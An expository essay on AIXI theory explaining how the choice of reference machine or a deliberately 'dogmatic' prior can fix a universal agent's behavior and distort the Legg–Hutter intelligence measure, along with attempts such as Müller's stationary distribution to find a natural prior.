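If the agent departs from π even once, the dogma permanently stops affecting its actions. Every action then has value 0 in ν, so only the values in ξ affect its choice, and the agent acts as an ordinary AIXI with the mixture ξ would after the same history. This holds even if the departure does lead to a long series of zeros, or if someone forces the agent to depart.

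### Heaven and Hell on a forum

The researcher Stuart Armstrong explained the result with a simpler example in the forum post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*. Two environments, Heaven and Hell, both give a small reward ε whenever the agent outputs "0". Any other output leads to higher reward in Heaven but to reward 0 forever in Hell. One can choose a programming language that makes Hell more than 1/ε times as probable as Heaven. The probability of Heaven is then below ε/(1 + ε). Since no value exceeds 1, the expected value of any other output is also below ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore outputs "0", receives ε, and learns nothing about which environment it is in, because both environments give that reward. It does the same at every later step, even if it is in Heaven.

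The example has the same bound as the theorem, ε/(1 + ε), but a commenter pointed out that an AIXI in the real world would probably not receive exactly ε for outputting "0". The first percept would then rule out both Heaven and Hell, and the agent would rely on the rest of its prior. Armstrong replied that the example was only meant to show that an agent in Heaven can behave as if it were in Hell.

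The commenter proposed a better one, an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its prior gives weight ε to a standard universal prior and the rest to a Hell that generates percepts with the standard prior's probabilities as long as the agent prints that sentence. If the agent ever prints anything else, this Hell gives reward 0 forever. No percept can refute the Hell while the agent obeys, because its predictions match the standard prior's. This is the theorem's construction, with "print this sentence" as the policy π and the weights that Leike used a year later. The commenter also saw that the agent could escape if people punished it so consistently that it expected less than about ε from obeying. With a small enough ε, even this might fail, since stray events such as cosmic rays could occasionally produce a reward.

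Some readers saw nothing wrong with the agent's behavior, since always printing "0" is the right thing to do if Hell really is that probable. Armstrong answered that Hell is that probable only because someone built the prior to make it so. These positions are compatible, because AIXI correctly maximizes its expected reward under ξ′, and the theorem concerns where ξ′ came from.

Other readers thought of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent gives in to an extremely improbable threat because the threatened harm is enormous. One of them asked whether AIXI could ignore everything with a probability below one in a billion. Armstrong pointed out that this would not help, because a bad choice of language makes the threatening world probable. In the example with ε = 1/1024, that world has a probability of 99.9 percent, so a rule against small probabilities would, if anything, remove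 the alternatives.

Another reader suggested that an operator could override the agent's controls during a training phase and force it to try other outputs. This would work immediately against the prior in the theorem, because a single forced departure is enough. The person who gave the "I am stupid" example doubted that it would work in general. A prior could also give a large weight to a world that is indistinguishable from ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no training phase would test that belief.

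### Which behaviors a prior can produce

Two corollaries make precise how far a designer can control AIXI. According to the first, for every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that every AIXI based on ξ′ satisfies

|V_ν^AIXI − V_ν^π| < ε

in every environment ν, computable or not. Here the values are those at the start of the agent's life. In other words, AIXI earns almost exactly what π would earn, wherever it is.

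The theorem alone does not give this, because in some environments the agent breaks out. Leike and Hutter close the gap by making sure that any breakout comes late. With geometric discounting and a factor of 0.9, for example, the proof for ε = 0.01 goes as follows:

1. The rewards after step 44 carry less than 1 percent of the total weight. Two policies that agree for the first 44 steps therefore differ in value by less than 0.01 in any environment.
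2. There are only finitely many histories of up to 44 steps, because there are finitely many actions and percepts.
3. After each of them, the value of obeying π is positive according to ξ. The mixture always contains an environment that produces exactly this history and then pays 1 forever.
4. Among finitely many positive numbers there is a smallest one. If the dogmatic prior uses an ε′ below it, AIXI obeys π for at least 44 steps, whatever happens.

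A rough count shows how small ε′ may have to be. If there are four possible percepts, each takes two bits, so an environment that reproduces 44 percepts and then gives reward 1 forever takes about 88 bits plus some overhead. The value of obeying is at least this environment's weight, so an ε′ somewhat below 2^(−88) is enough, even for an agent that receives nothing but zeros.

The other corollary is for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. For any policy, there is a universal mixture under which only that policy's actions are optimal until the agent's life ends. The policy need not be computable, since a finite table can list everything it does in m steps. The mixture depends on the policy, unlike the indifference prior, which is a single prior that makes all policies optimal.

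The first corollary is also the basis of the proof that Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the prior.

### Bits, arms and loops

Orseau's theorem left open whether AIXI succeeds in easier classes of environments. Leike and Hutter examined several of these classes and found that AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed in them without further assumptions about the reference machine.

In sequence prediction, the agent guesses the next bit and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the sequence is all zeros and the policy π guesses 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, so that it is right on every third bit. Its value stays close to 1/3, far above a threshold of ε = 1/1024, so once AIXI has learned what reward to expect from following π, it has no reason to deviate from it. AIXI is then right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time and Solomonoff's predictor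 would make only a few errors.

The dogmatic AIXI learns from its rewards which bit came up each time, and it soon predicts with near certainty that its next guess of 1 will earn nothing. It still guesses 1 because it assigns a probability of more than 99.9 percent to a world in which it would receive no future reward if it guessed 0 at that point.

A bandit problem is a choice among several slot machine arms with unknown payouts. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI always pull any given arm whose expected reward is not zero, such as one with an average reward of 0.3 when another averages 0.9. Unlike the agent in the earlier example, which gave up on the better of two arms after trying it and getting unlucky, the dogmatic agent never tries the better arm. In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can similarly keep the agent in a loop. For example, a robot might move back and forth between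 two rooms forever for a reward of 0.1 per step, although a third room gives 1.

*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the effect of a bad prior with a program that runs small versions of universal agents. A Bayesian agent stands on a grid that has no traps, but it starts with a high probability, though less than 1, that all the squares next to it are traps. It never finds out that they are safe, and it does almost as badly as possible.

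One of two exceptions Leike and Hutter note is that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it always looks only one step ahead. They explain that such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it, since it cares only about the next reward. In the sequence of zeros, π regularly requires a guess of 1, and the correct guesses that come later don't count for this agent. Once it has learned the sequence, guessing 1 at such a step is worth almost nothing, while guessing 0 is worth nearly 1/1025. The agent therefore guesses 0, which departs from π and ends the dogma.

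The other exception is an agent with a growing effective horizon in ergodic Markov decision processes, the case to which Hutter applied the self-optimizing theorem. Leike adds that the agent's mixture must contain only ergodic processes. AIXI does not meet this condition because its mixture contains many environments with hells, and a dogmatic prior can make it act to avoid them even if its actual environment has none.

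The growing horizon matters too. An ergodic process may contain a state that takes the agent a million steps on average to leave. For an agent that looks only a few dozen steps ahead, such a state is hardly better than hell, so the threat of it deters the agent just as well.

Apart from such exceptions, the results apply to Bayesian agents in general. AIXI is vulnerable because its mixture includes environments that punish a single action forever. Any other mixture that includes such environments is also vulnerable if the designer can set the weights freely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that learn alongside other agents, still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI may never converge to optimal behavior.

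### A change of ten bits

In prediction, the cost of a bad machine depends on how many extra bits it takes to run the programs of one machine on the other. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these numbers for their own constructions, with U as the good machine and U′ as the bad one:

| Prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
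| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can simulate itself. Running the bad machine on the good one requires a description of U plus either the lifetime m or both the policy π and the number ε, depending on which bad machine it is. K(π) is small for a simple policy such as always pressing left.

In the other direction, the ordinary mixture's programs need only −log₂ ε extra bits under the dogmatic prior, which is 10 bits for ε = 1/1024. The following comparison uses this figure, which fits Leike's later version, where the ordinary mixture has a weight of exactly ε. In the mixture ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, the weight is 1/2048, so the programs need 11 extra bits. A machine for Leike's later version removes the first ten bits of a program and runs the rest as U would. If those ten bits are not all zeros, the machine also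 compares the agent's actions with π and returns only zeros after the agent first departs from π.

Ten extra bits in the interpreter cause Solomonoff's predictor to make at most ten extra errors. Under the dogmatic prior, they can make AIXI press the left button for as long as it expects a value of more than 0.001 from doing so, which may be forever. The interpreter's length therefore puts no useful limit on the damage, which is why AIXI has no invariance theorem. The indifference prior is weaker evidence for this, because its machine adds one bit for every step of the agent's life. Neither result settles whether the dogmatic prior matters if nobody would choose such a machine.

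Leike's thesis contains a third bad prior, for which the penalty in this direction is zero. It is aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs for which a formal proof of limited length shows that they never overstate the value of their own policy. At each step it runs these programs and follows the one with the highest claimed value.

Suppose the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The machine U′ does everything U does, but at step k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in these axioms. If it finds one, it outputs a value of 2, which is too high because values never exceed 1. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and U′ behaves like U. But a proof that some program never overstates its value on U′ would imply that the search never succeeds, and so would prove the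 axioms consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. No program therefore passes AIXItl's test, however much time and however long a proof it allows, so AIXItl has no policy to follow. Leike named the prior defined by U′ the Gödel prior.

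## Why the intelligence score depends on the prior

Ten extra bits in the reference machine can determine both how AIXI behaves and how it scores on the measure by which it is supposed to be the most intelligent agent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed this measure to define intelligence for any system, not only for people. It compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

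### From a sentence to a formula

Goals enter the formula as rewards, since an environment that gives a reward for winning at chess makes winning the agent's goal. The wide range consists of all computable environments. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones. Their reason was that an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks how 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the right answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. The score of a policy π is

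Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V_ν^π

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class. By this formula the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, since it can exploit regularities in many simple environments.

Legg and Hutter left out discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They wanted a single definition of intelligence, and a discount rate would have been a free parameter. The choice of reference machine remained a free parameter, because K is defined only relative to such a machine.

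Leike and Hutter study a version with discounting and with any universal prior w:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν) V_ν^π = V_ξ^π

All values here are measured at the start of the agent's life. AIXI maximizes V_ξ^π, so it has the highest score by construction, but only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also notes this condition.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though they thought there was some protection because the change alters every weight by at most a constant factor. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity and expected that the choice among simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They nevertheless described the measure as free of subjective criteria in the same list of properties.

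### One environment can decide the score

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure needs some such restriction. Take any environment μ and an ordinary machine U. Hibbard's new machine treats programs as follows:

- The one-bit program "1" runs μ.
- A program that begins with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 never halts.
- A program that begins with eleven 0s runs as it would on U with those 0s removed.

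On this machine, μ has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of at most 2^(−11), which is less than 0.0005. Every agent's score is therefore within 0.0005 of half its value in μ. If μ is the game of chess, the measure ranks agents almost entirely by how well they play chess, and Deep Blue ranks near the top.

A useful intelligence measure has to favor some environments over others. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because an environment's past gives no information about its future.

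Hibbard thought it would be interesting to find a universal machine that makes all scores nearly equal, and saw that this would be easier if the measure summed over programs instead of environments. The 2015 indifference prior sums over programs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 44-bit key is enough to bring the scores of all policies within 0.01 of one another.

### Rigging the agent and rigging the measure

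All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because every policy gets 1 in heaven and 0 in hell, and the prior gives both environments positive weight. A version of AIXI that minimizes its expected reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

No computable policy reaches the top or bottom score exactly, but Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to any score that some policy achieves. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that follows a table of everything AIXI would do in its first 44 steps, then presses left forever, scores within 0.01 of AIXI. With four possible percepts, the table needs about 10^26 entries and nobody knows how to fill it in, but it is computable because it is finite. Legg and Hutter had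 already answered the objection that a giant lookup table could pass for intelligent, writing that they care only about how well an agent performs.

The scores need not form a continuous scale. Let ν be an environment in which pressing left first leads to heaven and pressing right first leads to hell, and let the measure use the mixture

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

A policy that presses left first scores more than 0.999, and one that presses right first scores less than 0.001. Only a policy that chooses its first action at random can score in between. The scores of two agents that take the same first action differ by less than 0.001, even if one is AIXI and the other never learns anything.

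An AIXI can score almost as badly as a version of AIXI that minimizes reward. A table of the minimizing agent's first 44 actions gives a computable policy whose score is within 0.01 of the minimum. A dogmatic prior for this policy then gives an AIXI whose value in every environment is within 0.01 of the policy's. By the original measure, this AIXI scores at most 0.02 above the lowest possible score, but it still has the top score by the measure that uses its own prior.

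One can also leave AIXI as it is and rig the measure. Suppose that AIXI's first action is to press left. Let ν now send every agent that presses left first to hell and every other agent to heaven, and give ν a weight of 0.99. The table compares AIXI with an agent that only ever presses right, using invented scores of 0.6 and 0.2 for the original measure:

| Agent | Original score | Score by the rigged measure |
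|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.6 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 |
| Always right | 0.2 | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992 |

The original environments keep a hundredth of their weight, which corresponds to less than seven extra bits. Hibbard had sketched a similar construction in 2008. His environment contains a table of AIXI's possible behavior over its first n steps and gives AIXI no reward during those steps.

With a suitable prior, any computable policy can score within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter derive this from the dogmatic prior, but there is also a direct proof. For example, take the policy "do nothing" and an environment that gives reward 1 as long as the agent does nothing and reward 0 forever once it does something. If the prior gives this environment a weight of 0.99, "do nothing" scores at least 0.99, and no policy can score more than 1.

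### Why invariance does not protect the ranking

In prediction, ten extra bits add at most ten errors. In an intelligence score, they divide a weight of 2^(−K) by 1,024.

Suppose that every program for U runs on U′ with at most ten extra bits. Each environment then has at least 2^(−10) times its old weight, so each policy has at least 2^(−10) times its old score. A policy that scored 0.6 on U must score at least about 0.0006 on U′. If the weights sum to 1, the policy missed 0.4 of the available reward on U and must miss at least about 0.0004 on U′, so its new score is at most about 0.9996. Scores always lie between 0 and 1, so these bounds rule out very little.

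A change of one bit in program length can reverse the ranking of two agents. If AIXI presses left first and scores 0.6, and an agent that always presses right scores 0.2, a new prior can give weight 1/2 to an environment where pressing left first earns 0 and pressing right first earns 1. The programs for the original environments become one bit longer, which halves their weights. AIXI now scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the other agent scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. One bit is enough for any two policies with different first actions, because the new environment can give the lower-scoring policy an advantage of 1/2, while the other policy's lead in the original environments shrinks to less than 1/2.

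### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI is Pareto optimal under any prior, but so is every other policy. For any policy and any given rival, the class of environments includes some in which the policy earns more reward than the rival. Leike and Hutter call these buddy environments.

1. Suppose that some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then a rival π̃ does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
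2. The two policies must act differently at some point. Let h be a history that both can produce and after which they choose different actions, at some step k at which future rewards still count.
3. The buddy environment μ first replays the percepts of h, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action that π takes after h, it gets reward 1 forever. If it takes any other action, it gets reward 0 forever.
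4. Both policies get the same rewards in μ before step k. From then on π gets everything and π̃ gets nothing, so the value of π is higher by Γ_k/Γ_1, the share of the total weight that lies at step k and beyond.
5. The rival therefore does worse than π in μ, which contradicts step 1.

μ is computable even if the policy π is not, because μ's program needs only a finite list of percepts and one action. μ also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds in much smaller classes of environments too.

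Buddy environments can also reverse the ranking of policies that act the same at first. If two policies π and π̃ first differ at step 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, then Γ_5/Γ_1 is about 0.66. Suppose the prior puts weight 3/4 on μ, a buddy environment for π, and 1/4 on the original mixture. Then π gains 0.49 over π̃ in μ and can lose at most 0.25 elsewhere, so π ranks higher. Using a buddy environment for π̃ instead reverses the order. The ranking of any two policies that ever act differently while rewards still count therefore depends on which universal prior is chosen.

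*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly doubts that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of the Legg–Hutter measure. Such a property would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or hold regardless of them, and if it held regardless, it would surely be weak. Pareto optimality is an example of such a weak property. It holds on every machine, but the policy "do nothing" also has it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine, and they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

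### Agreeing on one machine

A measure that depends on a convention can still be useful, as long as everyone uses the same one. Legg and Veness (2011) took this approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turning the formula into a practical test whose result they named the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Nobody can compute K, so the test generates programs by choosing symbols at random until a program ends, runs the agent in each resulting environment, and averages the total rewards. Short programs come up more often, which gives simple environments more weight. The reference machine is a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for random numbers. A program has 1,000 computation steps to respond to each action, and the test discards programs that take longer. The first bit of each program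 determines whether the test reverses the sign of all rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. From lowest score to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning algorithm), and MC-AIXI (an approximation of AIXI). MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others in shorter runs because it learns slowly. The results stayed qualitatively the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, enlarged the observations, or swapped the order in which programs output observations and rewards.

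These variants are all close relatives of one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their experiment as a single data point. They call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, but they were hopeful because BF was the first and only machine they tried. Their result doesn't conflict with the theorems, because a ranking that one deliberately chosen bit can reverse may well survive changes that nobody aimed at a particular agent.

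Legg and Veness also expected AIXI to do well on any machine if agents are allowed to practice on sample environments before the test. Practice could help the AIXI that loses everything with its first press, since a few failures would be evidence for trying the other button. But it would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which sticks to its policy during practice too, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

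Other questions remain even after people agree on a machine. Hibbard noted that on any machine a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* illustrates this with a threshold of 100 bits, though the actual threshold depends on the machine. Almost all environments are more complex than that, but the simpler ones almost completely determine an agent's score. Hibbard also questioned the preference for short programs. Shorter programs are better when an agent is looking for an explanation, but in this measure the programs are the test questions, and longer ones are harder. Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would make them more like the physical world, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length.

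### Requiring symmetry

One can require the machine to have certain properties instead of naming a specific machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose symmetry between reward and punishment. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so every environment has a dual in which all rewards have the opposite sign. Every policy also has a dual, which acts as the original would if the signs of its rewards were flipped. The value of the dual policy in the dual environment is minus the value of the original policy in the original environment.

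Alexander and Hutter call a machine symmetric if every environment is exactly as complex as its dual. On such a machine,

Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

A policy that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. Symmetry therefore prevents the rigging that gave "do nothing" a score of 0.99, because the environment that rewards idleness has a dual of equal weight that punishes it.

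Symmetric machines are easy to build. Alexander and Hutter start from any universal machine and require every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After POS the program runs as before, and after NEG the machine reverses the sign of every reward, so every environment has a dual with a program of the same length. But because this construction works for any universal machine, requiring symmetry still leaves many machines to choose from, and some of them give absurd scores.

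Take an agent that presses left first, repeats this if the reward was positive, and switches to the right button if it was negative. Consider the following environment and its dual, where the first reward is the same for both buttons and all rewards after the second step are 0:

| | Environment | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second reward for pressing left | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second reward for pressing right | 0.9 | −0.9 |

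The agent gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in the environment and −0.1 − 0.9 = −1 in the dual environment. A symmetric prior can give each environment a weight of 0.495. The agent then scores about −0.89, while the dual agent, which stops doing whatever was just rewarded, scores about 0.89. Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale, but it does not ensure that agents that respond sensibly to rewards score above zero.

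Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine may be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. One could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This uses Hibbard's construction for a useful purpose, but it gives up the 2007 aim of a single definition, because choosing a machine for each purpose produces a family of definitions with the machine as a free parameter.

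### The measure in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure to describe how AI might develop beyond the human level. Legg, Hutter and Orseau are among the co-authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. They describe a continuum of intelligence with AIXI as its endpoint. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. They say that they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally and need no exact thresholds.

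An overview of AIXI describes its universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles of algorithmic information theory. The maxims of Epicurus and Ockham support the form of this prior, but they apply equally to every reference machine. The formula 2^(−K) yields a reasonable prior on the reference machine Plain, a distorted one on Rigged, and a dogmatic one on a machine whose interpreter is ten bits longer. The choice of machine therefore determines the prior, and the 2015 theorems concern that choice.

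Genewein and colleagues later concede part of this, reporting that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit but that it may matter in practice. The argument about the limit is sound for prediction, but it does not apply to intelligence scores. The measure's weights are fixed before the agent's first action, and the effect of a constant factor in those weights does not shrink however long the agent lives.

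As a possible remedy, they suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would correct many false beliefs but not all of them, because an environment that reproduces all the training data and only afterward punishes departures from a certain policy fits the data as well as the same environment without the punishment.

This problem doesn't affect Genewein and colleagues' descriptions of AGI and ASI, which compare machines with people on tasks that people care about, but it does affect their endpoint. They are right that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. They also write that AIXI is guaranteed to eventually outperform more specialized algorithms as a set of benchmarks broadens and approaches the Legg–Hutter score. This holds if the benchmarks approach the score for AIXI's own machine. Each universal prior defines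 a different scale with a different AIXI at the top, and the AIXI of one scale can be close to the bottom of another.

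## The search for a natural prior

The dogmatic prior would matter little if theorists had a rule that excluded it. Most people who compare the languages Plain and Rigged can immediately tell which one is contrived, but it is much harder to state a rule that matches their judgment without already assuming a preferred language. In 2015, Leike and Hutter called finding such a rule a big open question and saw no answer in sight.

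### A random walk among machines

Rigged can run every Plain program with one extra bit, while Plain needs an interpreter of more than 1,000 bits to run Rigged programs. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to use this asymmetry to define how unnatural a machine is. A machine would count as unnatural to the extent that other machines need long programs to simulate it, and the definition would take all universal machines into account at once.

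The first bit of a program turns a machine into another machine, the one that handles the rest of the program in the same way. After reading a 0, for example, Rigged behaves exactly like Plain. Müller imagined a walk that moves from machine to machine by tossing a coin for each bit, and that avoids any bit leading to a machine that is no longer universal. A machine that takes a long interpreter to reach should be a rare stop on this walk. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share μ(U) of its time at each machine U, these shares would satisfy

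μ(U) = Σ μ(V) P(V → U)

where the sum runs over all universal machines V, and P(V → U) is the probability that the walk moves from V to U. Such a set of shares is called a stationary distribution. One could then average the probability of a string over all machines, with μ as the weights, and no single machine would matter.

Suppose that Plain and Rigged were the only two machines and that the whole interpreter counted as one step. The walk would always move from Rigged to Plain, because the other bit leads to a machine that can only print s. It would move from Plain to Rigged with a probability of about 2^(−1000), so in the long run it would spend about that fraction of its time at Rigged, which is the result Müller was hoping for.

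With all universal machines included, however, no stationary distribution exists. Müller proved this with an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, and so on. Machine M_i reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0 and into M_{i+1} otherwise. Every machine in the series is universal, since enough zeros always lead to the ordinary one. But the walk passes from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, from M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never returning.

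The walk can reach M₁ from any machine, so it eventually leaves any given machine for good. Its long-run share of time at each machine is therefore zero, and the shares cannot add up to 1. Müller compared M₁ to a computer virus because it mostly simulates slightly altered copies of itself.

A stationary distribution does exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set turns into the same universal machine whenever a fixed string u appears in the input, so the walk keeps returning there. But somebody has to choose u and that universal machine, and the resulting weights need not match anyone's intuition. Müller showed that the weight of a machine D, divided by that of a machine C, lies between 2^(−a) and 2^b, where a is the length of the interpreter for D on C and b is the length of the interpreter for C on D. If Plain and Rigged both belonged to such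 a set, the weight of Rigged could be anywhere from about 2^(−1000) times to twice that of Plain.

### Why renaming defeats the attempt

Müller's second proof explains the failure better than the first. Suppose a machine called Plain* runs every program as Plain would, except that it prints the patternless string s where Plain would print a row of 1,000 zeros, and prints the zeros where Plain would print s. On Plain*, a short loop prints s, while the row of zeros needs a program of about 1,000 bits.

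Applying the same rule to the output of every other machine gives a renamed version of each. If Plain simulates a machine with a certain string of bits, Plain* simulates the renamed version with the same bits. Plain and Plain* therefore have equivalent positions in the network of simulations, and no fact about which machine simulates which, or how many bits that takes, can distinguish them. A stationary distribution over all universal machines would have to give both the same weight, and give s and the row of zeros the same probability. Other renamings extend this equality to infinitely many strings, so the probability of each would have to be zero.

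Smaller sets of machines have a related problem. If a set has a stationary distribution, then renaming the outputs of all its machines gives a set that also has one, and there is no basis for calling either set the natural one.

Müller gave the argument a physical interpretation. To measure the complexity of the state of a gas, a physicist must first write the positions and velocities of its particles as a string. There are many formats for this, any two differ by a renaming, and the complexity of the state depends on the format. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. Müller argued for this conclusion but did not prove it as a theorem, and it applies to criteria that treat all encodings alike. A criterion may still rely on something outside the mathematics, such as the world in which the agent will act.

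### Short interpreters in both directions

A more modest plan is to start from an ordinary reference machine U and admit another machine only if each can simulate the other with a short interpreter. Hutter had already considered this requirement in one direction in his 2005 book. Leike and Hutter added the other direction and explained that the two together should limit how much bias anyone can introduce by giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments.

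With a limit of, say, 500 bits, the test excludes Rigged. It also excludes the indifference prior for any agent that lives longer than 500 steps. But it allows the dogmatic prior, because both interpreters are short for a simple policy, and one of them needs only ten extra bits if ε is 1/1024.

Lowering the limit does not help much. If the programs of U may become at most three bits longer, a designer can still choose ε = 1/8. AIXI then follows the chosen policy whenever it expects a value of more than 1/8 from it, so it will accept 0.3 even if another action would bring 1. Only a limit of zero bits excludes every dogma of this kind, and it leaves U as the only permitted machine.

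Leike and Hutter rejected the proposal for the more basic reason that it pushes the choice back to the reference machine. The distance between two machines doesn't show which one is contrived. Someone who started from the dogmatic machine would find that it passes the test perfectly and that Plain is ten bits away.

### Fitting the machine to the world

If mathematics alone does not single out a reference machine, perhaps we can choose one based on the real world. When Legg and Veness built their intelligence test, they thought that a complex reference machine should closely resemble the structure of the real world. For example, it could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Such a machine is much harder to develop, so they started with a very simple one.

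In *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) proposed that the agent should learn its reference machine. They accepted that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and Leike and Hutter later cited them when calling AIXI a relative theory. Ockham's razor is usually understood as the claim that simple explanations of the world tend to be true. This cannot hold for every reference machine, since what is simple on one can be complex on another. Sunehag and Hutter therefore treated the razor as an instruction to find a machine on which it holds, meaning one on which both the environment and good policies have short programs.

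Their method generalizes the idea behind expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between using the current model to fill in missing data and adjusting the model to fit the completed data. Here, the machine is the model being adjusted.

A machine adapted to an agent's experience will work well in situations that experience covers, but the dogmatic prior does its damage in situations it doesn't cover. If an agent has only ever pressed left, its history fits the dogmatic machine and Plain equally well, so that history provides no basis for moving from one to the other. An iterative procedure also needs a starting machine, which again has to be chosen.

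### The right prior or a period of training

In the forum discussion of the 2015 result, the commenter who had invented the "I am stupid" agent concluded that a prior that guides decisions needs to be more than universal, and that researchers have to work out which prior is right. Another commenter answered that no right prior exists, and that an AI should begin with a phase of pure learning in which an operator makes it try many things. This commenter argued that all universal priors should then lead to the same result, given enough time, but conceded that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long to correct. Some priors are therefore better than others in this view, even if the boundary is fuzzy.

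The first commenter then weakened the demand, suggesting that even if no prior is correct for everyone, one may be right for a particular person, and designers might extract it and build it into a machine. This narrowed the disagreement, but the second commenter pointed out that a person's choices are not enough to separate their prior from their utilities. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the probability of each world by the utility of what happens there, and only the product affects its choices. Someone who considers a world twice as probable but cares half as much about it will act in the same way.

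The first commenter objected that the learning phase can't rule out a world in which destroying the sun brings wonderful things. If a prior favors that world over the ordinary one by 99 to 1, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a thousand years of training, because both worlds give the same probability to every history in which the sun survives.

The first commenter therefore argued that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent already explores as much as it should, and inadequate with a bad one, because some dangerous beliefs remain unchanged. A learning phase would be useful if there were "semi-good" priors that reliably become good after a known amount of training, but the commenter knew of no proposal for such a prior.

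The second commenter replied that a real machine needs a learning phase even if its designers know the right formula. The machine cannot immediately calculate everything the formula implies, so at first it works with a distorted version of the prior. This is a good reason to train an agent that has a sound prior, but it does not show that training can replace a sound prior.

Others in the discussion wanted an ordinary prior, such as a mixture of all LISP programs that favors short ones, or one based on a common language like C++ with nothing strange added. One of them argued that every crazy prior would have some weight in such a mixture and that a little evidence would be enough to pick out the best one. That is true of a predictor, but an agent may never collect the evidence. Several people still suspected that only a language designed to cause the problem would cause it. Nobody offered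 a proof, and one participant who shared the suspicion said that instincts were not enough.

### The case for accepting a biased machine

Another response is to deny that the 2015 result reveals a defect. A concept that takes one word in one language may take a page in another, so the choice of machine builds assumptions about the world into the agent before it has observed anything. On this view, the universal prior never represented complete ignorance, and there is no reason to expect an agent with misleading assumptions to behave like one with accurate ones.

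The agent's caution is also defensible. Someone who is almost certain that a mushroom is deadly is right not to taste it, even if the belief is false. An agent that tasted it anyway would be safe from false dogmas, but it would also ignore true warnings, because it cannot tell which is which. On this view, AIXI avoids a test only when its beliefs imply that the test is not worth the risk, and no general agent can do better.

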